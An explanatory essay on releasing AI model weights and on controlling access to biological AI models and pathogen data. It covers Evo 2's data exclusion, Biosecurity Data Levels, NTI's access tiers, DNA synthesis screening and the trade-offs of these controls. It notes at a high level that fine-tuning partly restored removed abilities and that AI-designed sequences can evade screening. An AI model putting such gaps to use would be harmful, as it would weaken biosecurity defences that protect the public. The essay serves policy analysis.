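Independent research may be the best reason to release weights. Scientists often need the weights to study how a model works inside or to test whether its safeguards hold. They also need the model to stay the same so that others can repeat their experiments, but companies regularly retire closed models. Kapoor and colleagues add that a closed model's safeguards can prevent some studies, such as simulations of people's online behavior, including abuse.

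Much of this research doesn't require the newest model. Researchers studying how models represent facts can learn a lot from a year-old model. But research on a dangerous new ability may need the model that has it, and a developer could then give selected researchers access without publishing the weights. A real drawback is that the developer would choose its own critics.

Open weights also help companies compete, since a small firm can adapt a model without paying for its training or depending on a supplier that might raise its prices. They also spread power, because people with the weights can make different choices about what a model will and won't do, while the developer of a closed model decides this for all its users. Kapoor and colleagues think this variety could make the world less vulnerable to a fault in one popular model. The benefit will be smaller if most people adapt the same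 few open models.

These benefits come mostly from having capable open models available, and they don't require developers to release every new model's weights on the day it comes out. The danger comes mainly from models that can do something harmful that earlier open models couldn't. A model with Astra's hacking abilities and no safeguards would be more dangerous than gpt-oss, and a mistaken decision to release its weights could not be reversed. The case for delay is strongest for abilities like these, where defenders can use the time to prepare.

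The best argument against withholding Astra's weights is that delay by American companies won't stop Chinese ones. If an equally capable open model is four months away whatever OpenAI does, withholding the weights prevents only four months of misuse, and customers who want an open model will meanwhile get used to a Chinese one. But those four months are useful if vendors spend them patching. The argument also depends on Chinese developers continuing to release their strongest models, and they may reach the same conclusion about dangerous abilities that OpenAI and Anthropic did.

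## Can access be controlled instead of publication refused?

Scientists and AI developers can also use managed access, which means sharing a dangerous result only with people whose identity and reasons for wanting it have been checked. American officials tried to improvise such a system for the bird flu papers and gave up after three months. The same problem has since arisen with AI models trained on biological data, which combine the risks of a dangerous paper with those of open weights, and this time people are trying to write the rules in advance.

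### What biological AI models do

Evo 2 is a model from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California. It learned from DNA much as a chatbot learns from text, by training to predict the next letter in a sequence. Its training data contained more than 9.3 trillion DNA letters from bacteria, plants, people and other living things, according to the Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*.

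Evolution tends to remove harmful changes, so a mutation that makes a gene much less probable according to the model is probably harmful. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues used this to predict which mutations cause disease. They also built a program on top of Evo 2 that sorted variants of the breast cancer gene BRCA1 more accurately than earlier methods. Evo 2 can also write new DNA, up to the length of a small bacterium's genome, though a sequence that looks natural on a computer may not work in a cell.

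Some biological models could also help an attacker. Carter and Butchello (2026) point out in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that a tool that shows vaccine designers how readily a new virus might spread could help someone design a more dangerous one. Scientists have already used AI to design new viruses, although RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) notes that these infect bacteria, not people.

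The Evo team nevertheless released the weights, the code and the training data under an open source licence so that other researchers could examine the model, repeat the work and build on it. Most scientific journals and many funders expect such openness.

### What Evo's developers left out

Before training Evo 2, the team removed the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as people, animals, plants and fungi). They kept the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria.

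The drawbacks were almost entirely limited to virus research. Evo 2 predicted the effects of mutations in bacterial and human proteins about as well as the leading protein models did. For proteins from viruses that infect people, its predictions had no correlation with laboratory measurements. When testers tried to generate such proteins with it, the results were effectively random. This was intended, but it also means that Evo 2 is little help to scientists working on vaccines.

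Brixi and colleagues warned that further training might get round the exclusion, and later work has partly done so.

A developer who leaves data out of an open model depends on other people not adding it back. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, quoted in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), wants legitimate researchers to have access to sensitive data but says "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet".

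### Biosecurity Data Levels

Pannu is one of the scientists and lawyers who proposed controlling the data itself. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February, sets out the idea. The paper followed a call by more than 100 researchers, after a 2025 conference, to prevent harmful uses of biological AI. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), gives the details.

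The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The name imitates laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond. A dataset's level depends on what an AI model could be expected to learn from it. A table of ten thousand measurements may mean little to a human reader but still be very useful for training a model.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use them |
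|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern (this covers the vast majority of biological data) | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | The general make-up of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users with managed access, whose downloads the provider logs and limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as which species a virus can infect, for families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with an accredited identity, who get copies with hidden marks that help to trace a leak |
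| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause illness, or resist immunity and treatment | Users with approval for a particular purpose, working in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural ones | Users who pass screening in advance, under the closest monitoring |

The secure environment at the top two levels is a "trusted research environment". Researchers send their programs to the data instead of downloading the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY, which lets scientists study English patients' health records, already works this way. If researchers train a model on the most hazardous data, its weights have to stay in the environment too.

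The rules would cover only new data. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, explains that trying to remove information already online would probably fail, and would harm the research and public health systems that rely on it. She adds that most of the data for training future models doesn't exist yet.

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. They don't want NIH to run the system, because a body that pays for research may not judge its risks objectively. The rules would also bind privately funded scientists. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to an independent body. Both rights respond to complaints about NIH's committees on human genetic data, which can take months to answer a request and whose decisions are difficult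 or impossible to appeal.

### A flu dataset, step by step

Suppose a university laboratory plans to measure how well last year's flu vaccine works against several hundred strains from hospital patients. The lead scientist has to classify the data before collecting any. The strains' genetic sequences would be BDL-1 on their own but at least BDL-3 when linked to the vaccine measurements, because a model could learn from the linked data how flu avoids immunity.

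A committee at the university reviews her choice and decides on BDL-4 because flu can cause pandemics. She appeals, arguing that BDL-4 is for variants worse than known natural ones and that all of hers came from ordinary patients. The published definitions support both sides. The description of BDL-4 refers to enhanced variants, but its list of examples includes tests on any virus family with pandemic potential. Bloomfield and colleagues call their categories preliminary and expect the board to replace them with objective rules.

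Suppose she wins. A vaccine team elsewhere applies to use the data, gets approval for its project and runs its analysis inside the secure environment. It can take away averages and other checked results, but not the measurements. Anyone can still download similar measurements from earlier years from public websites. If a serious flu outbreak begins, the government lifts the restrictions.

The measurements that are already public may be the scheme's biggest weakness. Its supporters argue that the most useful data are still scarce. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* identifies functional data, which record what a gene or protein does, as a current barrier to more capable models. If so, controlling new measurements could matter a great deal. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone, and that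 they would have to revise their levels if models learned enough from plentiful data. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts doubt that leaving out pathogen data would have much effect, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data.

Evo 2's failure with human viruses is good evidence that data matter, but weaker evidence for this proposal. Evo's developers removed a whole category of existing genomes, while the BDL rules would leave those genomes public and restrict only additions to them.

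### Who may use the finished model?

NTI's framework, which Carter and Butchello published in January 2026, controls access to AI tools instead of data. It has four risk levels and is more lenient about using a model through an API, which keeps the model on the developer's computers, than about downloading it.

| Risk level | Example | Use through an API | Download of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
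| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of DNA or proteins that nobody has validated in a laboratory | Anyone | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns a virus used in gene therapy so that it avoids immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users | The same, with a reason to use it |
| 4, high | A model of high-risk pathogens, validated with new experiments on different variants | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason | The same, with a specific project that needs it |

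A tool's level depends first on how far someone could misuse it. Three things can raise the level: training on new experimental data, the ability to produce designs very different from anything in nature, and the ability to work across many kinds of organism. Evo 2 looks much like the example at level 2. If it belongs at that level, the framework would have let anyone use it online but required a check before anyone downloaded the weights.

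Suppose the vaccine team trains a model on the flu measurements and wants to share it. The model would probably be at level 4. A researcher in Lagos who wanted to use it through an API would first show that she belongs to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools, usually by giving a work email address. The team would confirm her identity by video call or from a government document. It would also look for evidence that she is part of the scientific community, such as publications or conference talks, and ask why she wants to use the model. To download the full model, she would also need evidence of her project, such as a grant letter, and her licence would forbid her to pass the model on.

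Someone without a university job can still count as "legitimate" by belonging to a relevant group or giving a reasonable explanation, so a community laboratory such as Genspace could presumably vouch for its members at the lower levels. *Know your scientist* proposes a rival scheme that relies more heavily on research institutions to vouch for users. It also screens the model's output and looks for suspicious patterns over time, much as banks look for money laundering. Companies that host models could adopt this scheme at once through their terms of service, but an amateur without an institution would find it harder to get access.

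Both schemes also rely on developers or hosts to notice unusual requests, and Carter and Butchello concede that methods for this are underdeveloped.

### Checking DNA orders

Another option is to leave the paper and the model open and control the materials. A design on a computer can't infect anyone until someone makes it, and most people would have to order the DNA from a company, which can check the order first.

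In DNA synthesis screening, the company making the DNA compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. For a harmless sequence, an affiliation with an institution is usually enough. If the order resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, the company often asks for proof that the institution is genuine and for signed approval from its biosafety officer. Scientists with a good reason can still get the DNA, and the research stays open to everyone.

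American law already makes a similar distinction for the most dangerous pathogens. The federal programme for them governs who may possess the organisms, but not who may read their genetic sequences, many of which are public (Judd, 2026, *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*).

Screening works only if the companies that make DNA do it and can recognise dangerous sequences. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) warns that sequences designed by AI can evade traditional screening because they may not resemble anything on the screening list. The commission concludes that no single measure can close all the gaps.

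### How Microsoft shared its results

In 2025 *Science* published a Microsoft team's study of this weakness in screening. Before publication, the team had warned makers of screening software, who had strengthened their programs, much as vendors patch a software flaw before the details become public.

The team published its main findings but judged that some of the data and tools could help people get past the checks. It arranged for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, to help provide them in tiers. Carter and Butchello describe an unnamed organisation with what appears to be the same material. The organisation was considering different conditions for different parts, depending on whether it had confirmed a person's identity, connection to the life sciences and reason for asking. Users would also sign an agreement on what they could do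 with the material.

This case was easier to handle than the bird flu research for two reasons. The makers of screening software most needed the details, and they were a much smaller group than the people with a claim to the flu results. They could also fix the problem, at least partly, before publication. Even so, the organisation in the case study had spent staff time on the arrangement, expected legal fees and work on export rules, and would have to check every new applicant.

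### The cost to university laboratories

A university team that built a model on a three-year grant often lacks the lawyers, secure computers and people to vet visitors that a large company or national laboratory already has. After the grant ends, someone still has to answer requests and pay for the computers, and the student who set up the system may have left.

Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to pay for computing and for shared platforms that host many models. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a secure environment that small laboratories can use, with fees to cover its running costs. Training AI models there would take far more computing power than most health research does, so it could be expensive. If the rules took effect before the funding was available, university teams might avoid the controlled kinds of research or leave them to companies.

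Scientists may also have little career incentive to use managed access. Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia, who sits on promotion committees, writes in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that it took years to persuade them to value open source software. He expects most of them to give little credit for a model released under managed access. A young scientist would then do extra work to share a model with fewer people and get less recognition for it. Richard Jefferson's BiOS licences failed partly because public researchers gained nothing by complying with them, and managed access could fail for the same reason.

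Journals could change this by accepting controlled data and models as a proper form of publication, as *Science* did for the Microsoft study. Scientists in Carter and Butchello's case studies had to negotiate with publishers one paper at a time. Journals also tend to publish papers after the data or models are already out. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the peer-reviewed version of the Evo 2 paper, appeared in *Nature* about a year after the team released the weights.

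Managed access can sometimes make data easier to use. Judd points out that a scientist who studies microbial diversity may need ten or more databases, each with its own formats and approval process. A single registration would save time. UK Biobank, which links genetic and medical data from 500,000 volunteers and checks who uses the data, has led to more than 18,000 papers. Controlled data can therefore be very productive, but patients' records rarely have to reach strangers on another continent within days, as outbreak data do.

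### Fairness to poorer countries

The researcher in Lagos may have a personal email address because her institute's server is unreliable, few publications because journals charge high fees, and no foreign colleague to recommend her, none of which makes her dangerous. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, established institutions. They suggest flexible criteria, and one interviewee wanted a human rather than an automatic check to decide.

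The strongest reply to the fairness objection is that an open model isn't necessarily accessible. A researcher can download Evo 2's largest version for free, but needs expensive hardware and some skill to run it. An API that does the computing may be more useful to her than the weights, especially if it is free. But it leaves researchers in other countries dependent on a foreign organisation that can turn them away or shut down. A platform run by the US government would put off some users abroad, and some scientists fear that identifying themselves could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation.

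Data controls could revive the grievance that led Indonesia to stop sharing flu samples in 2007. If Indonesian scientists sent in data and then had to apply to an American board to use the combined dataset, they would have good reason to stop again. Bloomfield and colleagues say that security concerns must not exclude researchers in poorer countries. They also say that the scheme can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Getting those countries to agree will be hard unless they help write the rules and decide who gets access.

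### Leaks

Managed access fails if one approved user posts the data online. Suppose that 200 laboratories each download a copy, and that each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any year. Over five years, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999^(200 × 5) ≈ 63%.

Now suppose that all 200 work inside one secure environment. It is a more tempting target, so give it a 1% chance of a leak each year, ten times that of a single laboratory. Over five years the chance is

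1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 5%.

These numbers are invented, but they show why the BDL proposal keeps its most sensitive data in one place and why NTI is stricter about downloads than about APIs. A single break-in at the central store, however, could expose every dataset in it.

Hidden marks in the data could help identify who leaked a copy, but Bloomfield and colleagues say such marks are hard to preserve when someone edits the data. A spy who actually works at a university would pass most of the checks.

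How much these failures matter depends on the attacker. A RAND report, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, concludes that limits on information and materials might stop individuals with few resources but not governments or well-funded groups. Controls could still be worthwhile, because there are far more individuals than governments, and individuals are harder to deter with threats of retaliation. For the same reason, the controls can be imperfect if they last long enough to be useful.

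### Would data controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?

In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), Turner praises the BDL proposal but asks how it would have worked in early 2020. Within weeks of the first genome's release on 10 January, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus enters human cells and how antibodies block it. Turner thinks much of this research would have been BDL-3 or BDL-4. Under the companion paper's definitions, even the first genome would apparently have been BDL-1.

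Bloomfield and colleagues foresaw the problem and proposed lifting restrictions during an outbreak. Turner objects that somebody has to decide when an outbreak has begun. In January 2020 nobody knew how far the virus would spread, and a panel might not have met yet. If the exception had depended on the World Health Organization declaring an international emergency, it would have started on 30 January, 20 days after the first genome appeared, or on 11 March, 61 days after, if it had depended on the organisation calling the outbreak a pandemic.

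The controls wouldn't have stopped work altogether, because vaccine companies would surely have qualified for access. But each application takes time, and a week lost in January could have delayed vaccines by a week in December, when thousands of people were dying every day. The delay would have been worst for those nobody expected to contribute, such as a small laboratory with an idea for a better test.

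The objection is strong against a rule that keeps data closed until a panel releases them, but weaker against a rule that automatically releases data on any new virus spreading among people and lets the panel restrict particular datasets later. Attackers gain less from data on a natural virus that is already infecting people everywhere. It is harder to decide whether to release data on how the virus could become worse, because health officials need them to prepare for new variants and nobody can withdraw them after publication. Quickly approving individual researchers for access to these data may be the best available compromise.

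An outbreak exception also can't make up for research that was never done. The COVID-19 vaccines built on years of work on related coronaviruses. If controls had discouraged that work in the 2010s, opening the data in 2020 would have come too late.

### What has been adopted

Most access controls now in use predate these proposals or are voluntary. GISAID, a database that many countries use to share flu sequences, already requires an institutional email address and agreement to its terms. NIH's All of Us programme gives researchers access to more detailed health data after further checks and training. Google DeepMind lets anybody use a version of AlphaFold 3, its protein structure model, through an API, but partly for commercial reasons it gives the weights only to people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation.

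Governments have moved more slowly. A congressional commission recommended in 2025 that the United States create a single access point for federally funded biological data, but Judd found in May 2026 that no legislation had created one. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, August 2026) still devoted an appendix to legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI. The federal policy of July 2026 mostly exempts computational work.

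NTI planned to define its risk levels more precisely and to build a demonstration platform with partners. Among funders, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccine development, has gone furthest. It has committed to providing its biological AI tools through a platform with broad and fair access. A funder like CEPI can deal with several of the objections because it already knows the scientists it supports and can pay for the computers. It can also make managed access a condition of its grants, which gives laboratories a reason to take part that Jefferson's licences never offered.
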